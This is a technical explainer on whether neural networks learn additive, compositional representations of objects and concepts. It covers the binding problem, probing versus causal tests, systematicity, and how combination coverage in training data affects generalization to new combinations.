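# Object-Level and Conceptual Representations in Neural Networks: Whether Training Produces Them and What They Improve

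## What does it mean for a network to represent objects and concepts?

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and uses the sum to compute the number it passes to the next layer. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs are close to the ones its designers want. Nobody decides in advance what a given unit will stand for. When a network learns to caption photographs or translate sentences, the knowledge it uses is stored in its weights, in whatever form training produced.

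Object-level and conceptual representations are one form a network's knowledge can take. In a network that has them, the internal activity corresponds to objects and properties in the data. For example, an identifiable pattern of activity stands for red, and a researcher can distinguish the information about one object in a picture from the information about its neighbour. Such a network should be easier for people to interpret, and it should handle new situations better because it can reuse representations it already has. Neither benefit is guaranteed, and a network can do well on familiar data without these representations.

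### Concepts, objects and relations

A representation is the pattern of activity that stands for an input or part of one, written as a list of numbers called a vector. In practice the list has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them.

A concept is a property or kind that recurs across many inputs, such as red, square or safety. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) places each picture in a grid with one axis for colour, another for shape, and so on, so that red squares occupy one cell.

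An object is a particular thing that has several such properties at once, for example a red square in a particular place. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) adopts a rough physical test for objects in vision. If you took hold of part of the scene and pulled, the object would be whatever came away with your hand. The paper contrasts these "things" with "stuff", the textures and materials that human vision seems to summarise statistically without picking out individuals.

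Whether something counts as a concept or an object depends on the level of description. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) define an object as a distinct set of features in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. They point out that "human" is a feature when the alternatives are chimpanzee and gorilla, but an object when the features are mammal, bipedal and vertebrate. Two objects may differ only in location, so location often has to count as a feature too.

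Relations such as "left of", "bigger than" and "chases" hold between objects, and swapping the two objects usually changes the meaning. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that a network can apply one relation to any pair of objects only if it describes all objects in a common format. If the numbers that encode size for cups are unrelated to those for dogs, the network has to learn "bigger than" separately for every pairing.

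### The additive representation

In the simplest proposal for how vectors could represent concepts, each concept has its own vector, and the vector for a combination of concepts is the sum of their vectors. Researchers call such a representation linearly factored. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give an example with two-number vectors in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If the vector for *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for *jump* is (0.6, 1.8), then the vector for *dogs jump* is (2.6, 1.5).

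A toy code for colours and shapes makes the consequences easy to see:

- red = (1,0,0,0)
- blue = (0,1,0,0)
- square = (0,0,1,0)
- circle = (0,0,0,1)

A red square is then (1,0,1,0) and a blue circle is (0,1,0,1). Red sets the first number to 1 whatever the shape, so a later unit that reads only that number detects red in a square, a circle, or a shape it has never received with red.

Real networks are rarely this tidy. A concept usually corresponds to a direction spread across many units, so no single number in the list represents "red". McCoy and colleagues note that stretching, rotating and shifting the whole space can make the lists unreadable to a person while leaving the geometric arrangement intact, and later layers can easily undo such changes. The toy code uses coordinates that make the arrangement easy to read.

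### The binding problem

Addition works well for one object. With two, it goes wrong:

| Scene | First object | Second object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | (1,0,1,0) | (0,1,0,1) | (1,1,1,1) |
| Blue square and red circle | (0,1,1,0) | (1,0,0,1) | (1,1,1,1) |

The two scenes differ, but their vectors are identical. The sum preserves all four concepts but not which colour went with which shape, and no later processing of the sum can recover that information. Keeping track of which properties belong to which object is called the binding problem. Greff and colleagues illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear, which such a code confuses with a green apple and a red pear. The same problem arises with roles in language. McCoy and colleagues observe that adding up the vectors for *cats*, *chase* and *dogs* gives the same total whether the sentence is *cats chase dogs*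 or *dogs chase cats*.

Giving each combination its own code, instead of building it from shared parts, removes the ambiguity. Let red square be (1,0,0,0), red circle (0,1,0,0), blue square (0,0,1,0) and blue circle (0,0,0,1). The first scene, with a red square and a blue circle, becomes (1,0,0,1), and the second, with a red circle and a blue square, becomes (0,1,1,0). But this loses the advantage of addition. The vectors for red square and red circle now have nothing in common, so what the network learns about one red thing doesn't carry over to another. The code also grows quickly, since ten colours and ten shapes need a hundred concept vectors, compared with twenty in the additive scheme.

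Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, call the shared kind of code compositional and the one-per-combination kind conjunctive. They tested which kind Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes in images and text, has. They showed it pictures of single coloured shapes and measured how similar its internal vectors were for each pair of shapes. A compositional code predicts intermediate similarity for two objects that share only a colour or only a shape, while a conjunctive code predicts none. The measured pattern correlated at 0.93 with the compositional prediction and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The two predictions overlap, since both have every object most similar to itself, so the gap between the figures matters more than the size of either. When the model had to find a target such as a green T in a crowded picture, its attention went mostly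 to distractors that shared a feature with the target. The sharing that should help with new combinations also seems to cause this confusion. Similarly, *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) explains errors in scene description by the number of feature-sharing triplets in a picture, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle.

Binding can also be measured in bits. Huang and colleagues write $F$ for the list of features present in a scene, $O$ for the list of objects present, and $Z$ for the network's representation. Knowing $O$ settles $F$, because the objects determine the features, but knowing $F$ does not settle $O$. Binding information is the amount by which the representation reduces uncertainty about the objects:

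$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If the two scenes in the table are the only possibilities and are equally likely, $H(O)$ is one bit. The sum (1,1,1,1) is the same for both scenes, so it does not reduce this uncertainty. Its binding information is therefore zero, even though it represents every feature correctly.

Huang and colleagues estimated this quantity in vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and keep one vector, called a token, for each patch, plus a summary token for the whole image. In scenes with several objects, the summary token held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch tokens held almost all of it. Whether such a model has binding therefore depends on which tokens one examines, and a later stage that relies on the summary token will mix up objects that the patch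 tokens keep separate.

Designers have proposed several remedies, including slots and tensor products. Slots reserve a separate vector for each object. Tensor products multiply each item's vector by a vector for its position before adding the results.

### Decoded, organised, used

The statement "the network represents red" can mean at least three things: that someone can tell from the network's activity whether the input was red, that the activity has a separate part for red which combines with other parts in a regular way, or that the network's output depends on that part. Each claim needs its own evidence, but papers often present evidence for one as if it established another.

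Researchers test whether information can be decoded from a network's activity by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from that activity. The probe usually multiplies the activity vector $h$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction. If the predictions are accurate on inputs held back from the probe's training, the activity contains the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, adds that the information may be left over from earlier processing and never used in later computation.

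Accuracy also depends on how powerful the probe is. A photograph's raw pixels already contain the colour and shape of everything visible in it, and a large enough classifier could extract both. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) uses only linear probes because a sufficiently powerful probe could get a perfect score through memorisation on any network that gives different inputs different vectors. Even a simple probe can score well by detecting a different property from the one being tested. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe for grammatical category may instead detect which word is present, and get the category right because most words belong to only one.

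A linear probe can decode a property perfectly even when the network does not combine properties consistently. Suppose a network represents each object with two numbers, with red squares at (0,0), red circles at (0,1) and blue squares at (1,0). If the representation were additive, changing a square to a circle would have the same effect for blue as for red, so blue circles would be at (1,1). If they are at (0.4, 3) instead, a linear probe trained on all four combinations can still separate red from blue without error. But for a probe trained on only the first three, the natural boundary is the vertical line at 0.5, halfway between the red and blue squares, so it misclassifies blue circles as red.

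To measure organisation, Uselis and colleagues (2025) instead fit one vector per concept and compute how much of the variation in the real representations is reproduced by sums of these vectors, on a scale where 1 means all of it. In the networks they trained, probes reached full accuracy when the additive structure was only beginning to form. As the table of scenes shows, high additivity does not indicate which features belong to which object. For objects, Greff and colleagues require separation, meaning that one object's features do not interfere with another's and that each object's features appear and disappear together.

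To show that a network uses a representation, researchers have to change it and watch the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer that they had trained to count black squares and rectangles, which it did without error. Their method, activation patching, copies part of the network's activity from one image into the processing of another. If the answer moves towards the first image's answer, the copied part matters. They compared the effect of patching with the accuracy of probes for the count, layer by layer:

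- In the final layers, probes read the count from the tokens of individual objects with over 90% accuracy. Patching those tokens changed nothing.
- In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same tokens. Yet copying the token of one object from a two-object image into a one-object image pushed the answer from 1 to 2.
- The summary token held a readable count by the middle layers, but patching it altered the answer only in the final ones.

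So a probe can miss information that matters and find information that doesn't. This was one small network on one artificial task, but similar gaps appear in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the features a probe relies on from those the model's output is sensitive to. Switching off the features common to both flipped the output far more often than switching off equal numbers of probe-only or random features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, which they then have to confirm with interventions. Interventions are also limited. Huang and Chang point out that patching identifies which tokens influence the answer but not what information those tokens carry.

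### New combinations and the challenge of 1988

All this structure is supposed to support compositional generalization, which is correct performance on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain the usual test with invented verbs. A learner meets "dax", "flug" and "flug twice", and then has to carry out "dax twice". A learner that stores only whole phrases would have to guess. In a well-known 2018 experiment, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands into actions, with "jump" appearing only on its own while other verbs appeared in every construction. The networks were nearly perfect on a random sample of held-out commands, but the recurrent networks scored only about 1.2% on new commands containing "jump".

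Thirty years earlier, Fodor and Pylyshyn had given a reason to expect such gaps in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity. By contrast, someone can learn any page of a phrase book without learning the others. They argue that speakers are systematic because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, so whatever can build one can build the other. Networks as they understood them have only nodes with causal links between them, so a network can have a node for one thought without having one for its reverse. They also reject the remedy of giving each combination its own code. If "John as the one who loves" is a single indivisible feature, it is no more related to "John as the one loved" than to any other feature.

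Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can be systematic, and even that it can implement a conventional symbol-processing machine. Someone could choose to build only networks that contain both nodes whenever they contain either. They object that this stipulates systematicity without explaining it, because association alone permits both systematic and unsystematic behaviour, so a theory needs some mechanism that enforces systematicity.

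Russin and colleagues recount two replies to the argument that networks cannot explain systematicity. Robert Hadley observed that one can also program a symbolic system to be unsystematic, so symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. David Chalmers argued that the argument would also rule out networks that implement a symbolic machine, since they have the same features it appeals to, yet everyone agrees that those networks are systematic. Both replies weaken the argument, but neither supplies a mechanism that would explain systematicity in networks. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) state in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that a single network with compositional abilities would not refute the argument, but a training method that reliably produces such abilities would contradict its main point.

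That makes the challenge one about training. Systematic training is training that rewards the reuse of parts in new combinations, and its designers have four levers:

- Coverage of combinations is the share of possible pairings, such as colours with shapes, that the training data contains.
- The objective is the quantity that training improves, and some objectives pay a network for grouping the parts of an object or predicting a concept where others pay only for the right label.
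- Practice tasks present many small problems with changing rules, so that memorised answers stop working and the network has to work out each rule from a few examples.
- Built-in constraints limit the forms a representation can take, for instance by reserving a vector for each object or by restricting which units may connect.

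## Why would one kind of structure help both the network and the person reading it?

Researchers often test vision models on dSprites, a collection of pictures that each show one simple shape. In the version Uselis and colleagues used for their 2026 paper, each picture has one of ten colours, three shapes, six sizes and ten orientations, and one of ten positions along each of two axes. These values can be combined in 180,000 ways. A network that stored every combination separately would need a vector for each, while an additive representation needs only 49 vectors, one for each concept value.

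A set of $k$ concepts with $n$ values each has $n^k$ combinations but only $nk$ values in total, and the gap widens quickly as $k$ grows. Adding a concept with ten values to dSprites would raise the number of combinations to 1.8 million and the number of concept vectors to 59.

These counts are the main reason to expect the same structure to help both a network and the person reading it. The network has less to learn, because what it learns about red from one picture applies to every other red thing. Even huge data sets leave out most combinations, so the network can't learn each one from its own examples. Uselis and colleagues found that most of the noun-adjective pairings they examined never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. The reader has less to inspect, because someone who knows what the 49 vectors stand for can predict the representation of any of the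 180,000 pictures, and how it would change if the shape turned from red to blue.

Researchers have proved theorems about the benefit to the network. The benefit to a person reading the network is mostly inferred from the same counts and depends on conditions that the theorems do not include.

### Filling in a missing combination

Suppose a network has the toy code for colours and shapes, and its training included red squares, red circles and blue squares but no blue circles. The three familiar vectors determine the fourth:

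blue circle = red circle + blue square − red square

(0,1,0,1) = (1,0,0,1) + (0,1,1,0) − (1,0,1,0)

Red and square are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. In the code with a separate entry for every combination, the same sum gives (−1,1,1,0), but the vector for a blue circle is (0,0,0,1).

The network computes the blue circle's vector from the picture, as it does for any other picture, rather than by doing this arithmetic. If the representation is additive, the equation predicts where that vector will be, and a classifier trained on the other three combinations can then classify the blue circle correctly.

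In 2025 Uselis and colleagues considered two concepts with $n$ values each. They proved that if the representation is additive, two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that correctly identifies both concepts in every other pair. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 pairs are enough to build a classifier that works on the other 80.

The proof arranges the familiar pairs in a ring where neighbours share a value. For three colours and three shapes, the ring could be red square, red circle, blue circle, blue triangle, green triangle, green square, and back to red square. Averaging the vectors of all pictures of one pair removes the effects of position, size and so on. Each average gives an equation, such as red + circle = the average for red circles, and solving these equations gives the concept vectors. Training never included a red triangle, but its vector equals the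 vector for a red circle plus the vector for a blue triangle minus the vector for a blue circle. In larger rings, some unseen pairs require longer sums.

The equations don't determine the individual vectors, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape changes none of the sums. One of the $2n$ equations is therefore redundant. The 2025 proof treats them all as independent, but its conclusion still holds because the classifier receives only the sums. By the same reasoning, $1 + k(n-1)$ well-chosen combinations determine all the sums for $k$ concepts with $n$ values each. For dSprites, where the concepts have different numbers of values, this takes 44 well-chosen combinations out of 180,000.

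The result also requires the concept vectors together to span $2n-1$ dimensions. This independence assumption prevents a change in one concept from having the same effect as a change in the other. Without it, objects could all be represented on a single line, with red and square each contributing 0 and blue and circle each contributing 1. That representation is additive, but a red circle and a blue square would both be at 1, so they could not be told apart.

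Uselis and colleagues report that the assumption often holds in practice, but warn that it can fail as the number of values grows. For example, sizes may lie along one line instead of each having its own direction. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues show that a linear classifier can still distinguish values that lie along a line, as long as different concepts use perpendicular lines.

Uselis and colleagues also tried the 2025 recipe on existing models, including CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. They recovered concept vectors from two combinations per value and used those vectors to classify the remaining combinations. The best model was over 90% accurate for some concepts, such as colour and background, but much less accurate for others. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. The recipe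 would have worked for every concept if these models were perfectly additive and met the independence assumption.

### When do new combinations require additivity?

The 2025 result shows that additivity is useful, but a network might handle new combinations without it. In 2026, Uselis and colleagues started by assuming that a classifier succeeds on new combinations, then worked out what structure its representation must have.

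Their setting has two parts. An encoder turns each picture into a vector and stays fixed. A linear readout, which has the same form as a linear probe, then gives each concept value a score, and the highest score wins. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, trains the readout with cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the readout gives the right answer a low probability. The readout has to meet three requirements:

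- **Divisibility:** for every combination, the readout assigns some region of the vector space to it. If three concepts have two values each, there are eight combinations and the readout draws three boundaries. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two numbers per picture are too few.
- **Transferability:** after training on any permitted selection of combinations, the readout classifies all combinations correctly, including the new ones.
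- **Stability:** readouts that learn from different permitted selections assign the same probabilities to the same picture.

The theorem covers $k$ concepts with two values each, under either of two rules about which combinations are used in training. Under the first rule, training uses any $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, which is just over half. Under the second, it uses $1+k$ combinations, a starting one and $k$ others that each differ from it in one concept. With ten concepts, there are 1,024 combinations, of which the first rule requires 513 and the second requires 11. With two concepts, both rules require three of the four combinations, as in the example of the missing blue circle.

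The proof is easiest to follow for colour and shape:

1. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent tends towards the one with the widest margin on both sides. The weights of this boundary point along the shortest line between the classes.
2. Choose a training selection with a single blue example. That example has to lie on the edge of the margin. Every blue combination is the only blue one in some permitted selection, and stability keeps the boundary the same for all of them. So all blue things lie on the same edge and get the same colour score, whatever their shape. The same goes for red things.
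3. The shortest line from the lone blue example could in principle end at a mixture of several red examples. But a neighbouring selection, with the roles of red and blue exchanged, needs a matching line in the opposite direction. The shape scores at the two ends are consistent only if each line ends at the counterpart with the same shape. Changing red to blue therefore moves the vector by the same step for squares as for circles, which is additivity.
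4. Changing the shape leaves the colour score alone, so the shape step has to be perpendicular to the colour step.

In symbols, if $c_i$ is the value of concept $i$ in combination $c$, then

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) = 0 \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

Here $z_c$ is the vector for the combination, and $u_{i,0}$ and $u_{i,1}$ are the vectors for the two values of concept $i$. The second equation means the steps for different concepts are perpendicular. For colour and shape, the vectors for the four combinations must be the corners of a rectangle.

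A slanted parallelogram shows why additivity alone is not enough here. Suppose red squares are at (0,0), blue squares at (1,0), red circles at (1,1) and blue circles at (2,1). This arrangement is additive because changing red to blue always adds (1,0) and changing a square to a circle always adds (1,1). If blue circles are missing from training, the widest-margin boundary for colour still classifies them correctly. But if blue squares are missing, the boundary is a vertical line at 1.5, and the blue squares fall on the red side. In a rectangle, the boundary is the same whichever corner is missing. The 2025 result does not need orthogonality because its classifier comes from solving equations, whereas the 2026 theorem requires ordinary training to find the right classifier.

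Conversely, with two-valued concepts and the same training, an additive representation with orthogonal steps always meets all three requirements. Under the rule that permits just over half the combinations, this follows from counting. There are $2^{k-1}$ pairs of combinations that differ only in colour, so any selection of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations must include both members of at least one pair, which is enough to determine the boundary.

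How much this proves about real networks depends largely on the stability requirement. Without it, Uselis and colleagues construct representations that allow perfect linear classification of every combination, yet reach only 0.32 on a scale of additivity where 1 is perfect. The requirement is strict, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. A developer usually trains a network once, on one data set, and doesn't need every other selection of data to produce identical probabilities. A network could therefore get most new combinations right with a representation that is only roughly additive.

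Divisibility has a consequence of its own, which holds for any number of values. If linear readouts are to classify all combinations of $k$ concepts, each vector needs at least $k$ numbers:

$$d \geq k$$

The number of values per concept doesn't affect this minimum, because all the values can share one axis. If value $c$ is at position $c$ on its axis and the score for value $j$ is $2jc - j^2$, then the score equals $c^2 - (c-j)^2$. This is highest when $j = c$, so the readout picks the right value however many there are. The larger of OpenAI's two CLIP models in the study represents each picture with 768 numbers, so it can support at most 768 concepts that combine freely and that a linear readout can identify.

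### How close existing models come

Uselis and colleagues then measured more than two dozen trained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from captioned pictures. The test images came from dSprites, from a set of computer-generated animals against various backgrounds, and from a set of photographs of objects. The additivity score is the share of variation that sums of concept vectors reproduce. Before calculating it, they discarded directions that the concept classifiers didn't use and rescaled the rest, so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score.

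The trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The directions of different concepts were also closer to perpendicular in the trained models than in an untrained network. Their average similarity was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained network, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel).

The researchers trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations they had held back. Models with higher additivity scores were more accurate on all three data sets. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where accuracy was near its maximum. They show the relationship in scatter plots, without a correlation coefficient.

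This fits the theorem but doesn't show that additivity caused the better performance. The models differ in size, training data and objective, and a generally better model might score well on both measures. The measures also aren't fully independent, because the same classifiers determine both the accuracy and which directions count towards additivity. Experiments that change the training data while keeping the network design fixed, as in the 2025 paper, are better evidence of what produces the structure.

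### Modular networks and the number of examples

A similar counting argument applies to the way a network computes. A modular network consists of separate modules, each with its own weights. If learning a function of one variable takes ten examples spread along its range, then learning a function of six variables takes a million at the same spacing. But if the function is a sum of six one-variable functions and each module handles one of them, the network has only about sixty values to learn, which is $nk$ rather than $n^k$.

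Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, made this argument precise for tasks of the form

$$y(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_{j=1}^{M} y_j(U_j^{\top}x)$$

Each of the task's $M$ parts depends only on $U_j^{\top}x$, a summary of the input $x$ in a few numbers. The number of examples required to reach a given error grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions for an ordinary network, but doesn't depend on it for a modular network of the same form as the task. The proof assumes that the network's output is a linear function of its weights, that the modules' outputs are added together, and that each module's input stays small however large the whole input becomes.

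The advantage was harder to obtain in experiments. When the task was to predict a sum of sine waves running in hidden directions, a modular network with random starting weights did worse than an ordinary network, apparently because gradient descent had trouble finding the right directions. Boopathy and colleagues therefore searched before the main training for input directions in which each module could fit the data with small weights, reasoning that wrong directions would require larger ones. Modular networks prepared this way beat both ordinary networks and modular networks with random starting weights. Contrary to the theory, the number of examples they needed still rose with the number of dimensions. The modules therefore have to match the parts of the task to provide the advantage.

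In one of their tasks, the input was several photographs joined together, and the network had to classify each one. The preliminary step made each module sensitive to a single photograph, which the researchers could see by displaying the module's weights as a picture. The structure that improved performance was also easy to read. But the researchers had assembled the task from separate photographs, so a person would recognise its natural parts.

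### Recognising parts is easier than reasoning with them

The 2026 theorem is about naming the colour and shape of something new. Many tasks also require a network to work something out from those parts, and a well-organised representation may not be enough for them. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied kernel models, which keep their representation fixed and learn only a linear readout. They considered representations in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, a class that includes the toy code.

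They proved that such a model can only add up values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred in training. For a familiar pair $(a,b)$, its output is

$$f(a,b) = f_1(a) + f_2(b) + f_{12}(a,b)$$

The last term lets the model memorise any answer. For a new pair this term is absent, which leaves $f_1(a) + f_2(b)$. That sum is enough for adding two numbers. It is also enough for ordering, where the model must infer that A beats C after learning that A beats B and B beats C, because the model can give each item a rank and subtract.

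It fails when the relation is equivalence. Suppose A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and the model has to give a positive output for items from the same group and a negative one otherwise. If none of the following pairs occurred in training, it needs:

- $f_1(A)+f_2(C)$ and $f_1(D)+f_2(F)$ to be positive
- $f_1(A)+f_2(F)$ and $f_1(D)+f_2(C)$ to be negative

But both lines contain the same four terms, so they have the same total, which can't be both positive and negative. Training on other pairs can't fix this.

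Lippl and Stachenfeld also found that models can fail on tasks solvable by adding up values. A model may partly memorise its training pairs even when it has found the right rule, or rely on accidental correlations in the training data. The researchers observed the predicted behaviour in several standard kinds of vision network. Their proof covers only fixed representations, so the limit on equivalence may not apply to a network that reorganises its representation during training.

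Another gap is binding, meaning which attributes belong to which object. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their description of each picture, a single list of concept values, doesn't record this. A representation could satisfy their theorem exactly for single shapes and still mix up the objects in a scene with two. Separate theorems about slots address when a network can learn to keep objects apart.

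### Why a reader might still be lost

The 2026 theorem starts from a given list of concepts, and the same vectors can be orderly for one list and disorderly for another. Suppose a network places red squares at (0,0), red circles at (0,1), blue squares at (1,1) and blue circles at (1,0). This arrangement is not additive for colour and shape, and no straight line separates the squares from the circles. But if shape is replaced with an invented concept that is true of red circles and blue squares and false of the rest, the four points form a rectangle with colour on one axis and the invented concept on the other. A researcher who tested for colour and shape would wrongly conclude that the network was disorganised, because the test left out the unnamed concept that, together with colour, organises the points.

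The theorem doesn't guarantee that even a familiar concept corresponds to a single unit. If blue adds (0.7, 0.7) and circle adds (−0.7, 0.7), the steps are orthogonal, but the second unit's value rises equally for both. A researcher can recover the two directions by averaging over labelled pictures, but will find only mixtures of blue and circle by examining one unit at a time. The theorem also applies only to the vector that enters the linear readout, so earlier layers can take any form that produces a suitable vector.

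*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates the two benefits more explicitly. It adds the length of a description of a model's parts to the length of the interpretation that connects those parts to concepts. Replacing 180,000 entries with 49 shortens the description, but the interpretation is short only if each of the 49 means something simple to the reader, as "red" does. Explaining a vector that stands for a mixture of texture, lighting and position could take a paragraph.

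An efficient code also doesn't have to use human categories. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) describes a representation through the sequences of symbols that compress it best, and notes that these sequences belong to no human language. Measurements by Uselis and colleagues hint at such a mismatch. In the models they studied, the vectors for an ordered concept such as size varied along a few directions, often one or two, while the vectors for discrete concepts, such as which animal a picture shows, needed more. The researchers suggest that these discrete concepts may consist of smaller attributes. If so, the network represents several concepts where their labels have one, "animal".

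## Which training data makes a network separate its concepts?

Suppose every red object in a training set is a square, every blue one is a circle and every green one is a triangle. A network trained to name both colour and shape can get every answer right from colour alone. If it does, adding more pictures of the same three kinds won't correct it, because its answers will still be right. Adding red circles would produce errors that training could correct, because colour would no longer predict shape.

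The theorems about additive representations assume that the network already has one. Whether training produces such a representation seems to depend heavily on how many combinations of concepts the data contains, and much less on how many pictures there are of each combination.

### A grid with missing cells

Uselis and colleagues (2025) controlled both quantities. They took two concepts with $n$ values each, which gives $n^2$ combinations, and trained on $k$ combinations for every value. Training therefore covers $nk$ combinations and leaves the other $n(n-k)$ for testing. With ten digits, ten colours and $k=4$, each digit appears in four colours and each colour on four digits, so 40 combinations are used for training and 60 for testing. Pictures of the same combination still differ in other ways, such as position or background.

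The researchers paired digit with colour in a coloured version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; animal with background in computer-generated scenes; and shape with colour in FSprites, a set of irregular shapes that they made themselves. For each grid they trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, from random starting weights. Two linear classifiers, one per concept, took the same final representation as input.

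They saved the network after each pass through the data and kept the version that scored best on the test combinations. A developer can't do this in practice, because they don't have the answers for new combinations. Selecting the version this way favours the networks, which makes their failures more convincing and their successes slightly less so.

With three values per concept and $k=2$, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations. On new ones, accuracy was 27 to 95% lower, and recognition of handwritten digits fell by about 78%. In every data set, accuracy on at least one concept fell by only 3 to 17%.

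Some of these results are worse than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. This is probably because each colour is missing exactly one shape in the training data. A network that has learned that red things are squares or circles will never answer "triangle", and the only new red thing in the test is a triangle.

### More pictures or more combinations?

Uselis and colleagues then used four times as many training pictures without adding combinations. Accuracy on new combinations stayed 60 to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used three values and $k=1$. Each colour therefore came with a single shape, as with the red squares and blue circles, and the network couldn't have learned which label goes with which property from any number of pictures. A supplementary experiment with photographs of real objects is a fairer test because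 it used $k=2$, and extra pictures didn't help there either.

Training on more combinations helped. On coloured MNIST, with 60,000 training pictures each time, raising $k$ from 4 to 8 increased accuracy on new combinations from 66% to 95%. More values per concept also helped, even with $k$ fixed. This is surprising at first, because two partners per value cover two thirds of the possible combinations when each concept has three values, but only a fifth when each has ten. Having more values may make it harder for the network to rely on rules about which values go together. However, variety did not always produce high accuracy. On FSprites, a network trained on each shape in 13 of the 14 colours was still only 80% accurate on the remaining one.

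Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, show the same pattern. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained such models from scratch on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 pictures of four simple shapes in eight colours. They then asked for combinations of shape and colour that were left out of training, and checked the results with fixed image-processing rules. For a given total number of pictures, covering more combinations improved accuracy, even though there were fewer pictures of each. Adding pictures of the same combinations brought no consistent gain. With 10,000 pictures covering 24 of the 32 combinations, the models drew every missing combination correctly.

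Sethi and colleagues also varied the number of shapes and colours, again with about 15,000 pictures each time:

| Colours each shape appeared with, on average | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 40% |
| 4 | 59–100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

Training on half of the combinations pairs each shape with four colours when there are eight colours, and with eight when there are sixteen. Models trained on the sixteen-colour grid were perfect, while those trained on the eight-colour grid often weren't, so the number of colours paired with each shape seems to matter more than the share of combinations used in training.

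However, when the models had to combine shape with the number of objects, they reached only 10% accuracy for shape and 46% for number, even when training covered 75% of the combinations. Most of these pictures contained touching objects that merged into one, which also makes the rule for counting them unreliable. The models also did poorly outside the range of values in training. When asked to place a circle at least four pixels beyond the area used in training, they succeeded 30% of the time, and raising the number of pictures from 10,000 to 80,000 made no clear difference. Sethi and colleagues scored only the finished pictures, so their results can't show whether the successful models represented colour and shape separately.

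Experiments on other kinds of task have had similar results but are harder to interpret. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot practised a third of the commands that could be built from a small vocabulary of verbs, adjectives and nouns. Cutting the vocabulary from 17 words to 11 reduced its success on the commands it hadn't practised from 85% to 29%. The cut also reduced the number of practised commands from about 60 to 16, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of vocabulary size from the effect of the amount of practice with each word. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes an experiment by Patel and colleagues in which models recognised new combinations of attributes better when objects came in more colours. It compares this to adding verbs to Lake and Baroni's command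 task.

### From shortcuts to additive structure

Uselis and colleagues compared the networks they had trained on different shares of the grid. They ran each network on 100 pictures of every combination, including the new ones, and measured three properties of its representations.

The first was decodability, the accuracy of a linear probe trained on all combinations and tested on further pictures. The second was additivity, the share of the variation that sums of concept vectors reproduce:

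$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert f(x) - (u_{\text{colour}(x)} + u_{\text{shape}(x)})\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert f(x) - \bar f\rVert^2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's vector for picture $x$, $\bar f$ is its average over all pictures, and the two $u$ vectors stand for the picture's colour and shape. The third was orthogonality, measured as the average cosine similarity between one concept's vectors and the other's.

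The networks fell into three groups:

| Share of combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Additivity | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Below 80% | Little sign of it | About chance |
| About 25–75% | 100% | Beginning to form | 60–80% |
| Above about 75% | 100% | Above 0.8 | Above 90% on most data sets |

Each row describes separate networks with different training data. Uselis and colleagues call the rows phases, but no single network passes through them as it trains.

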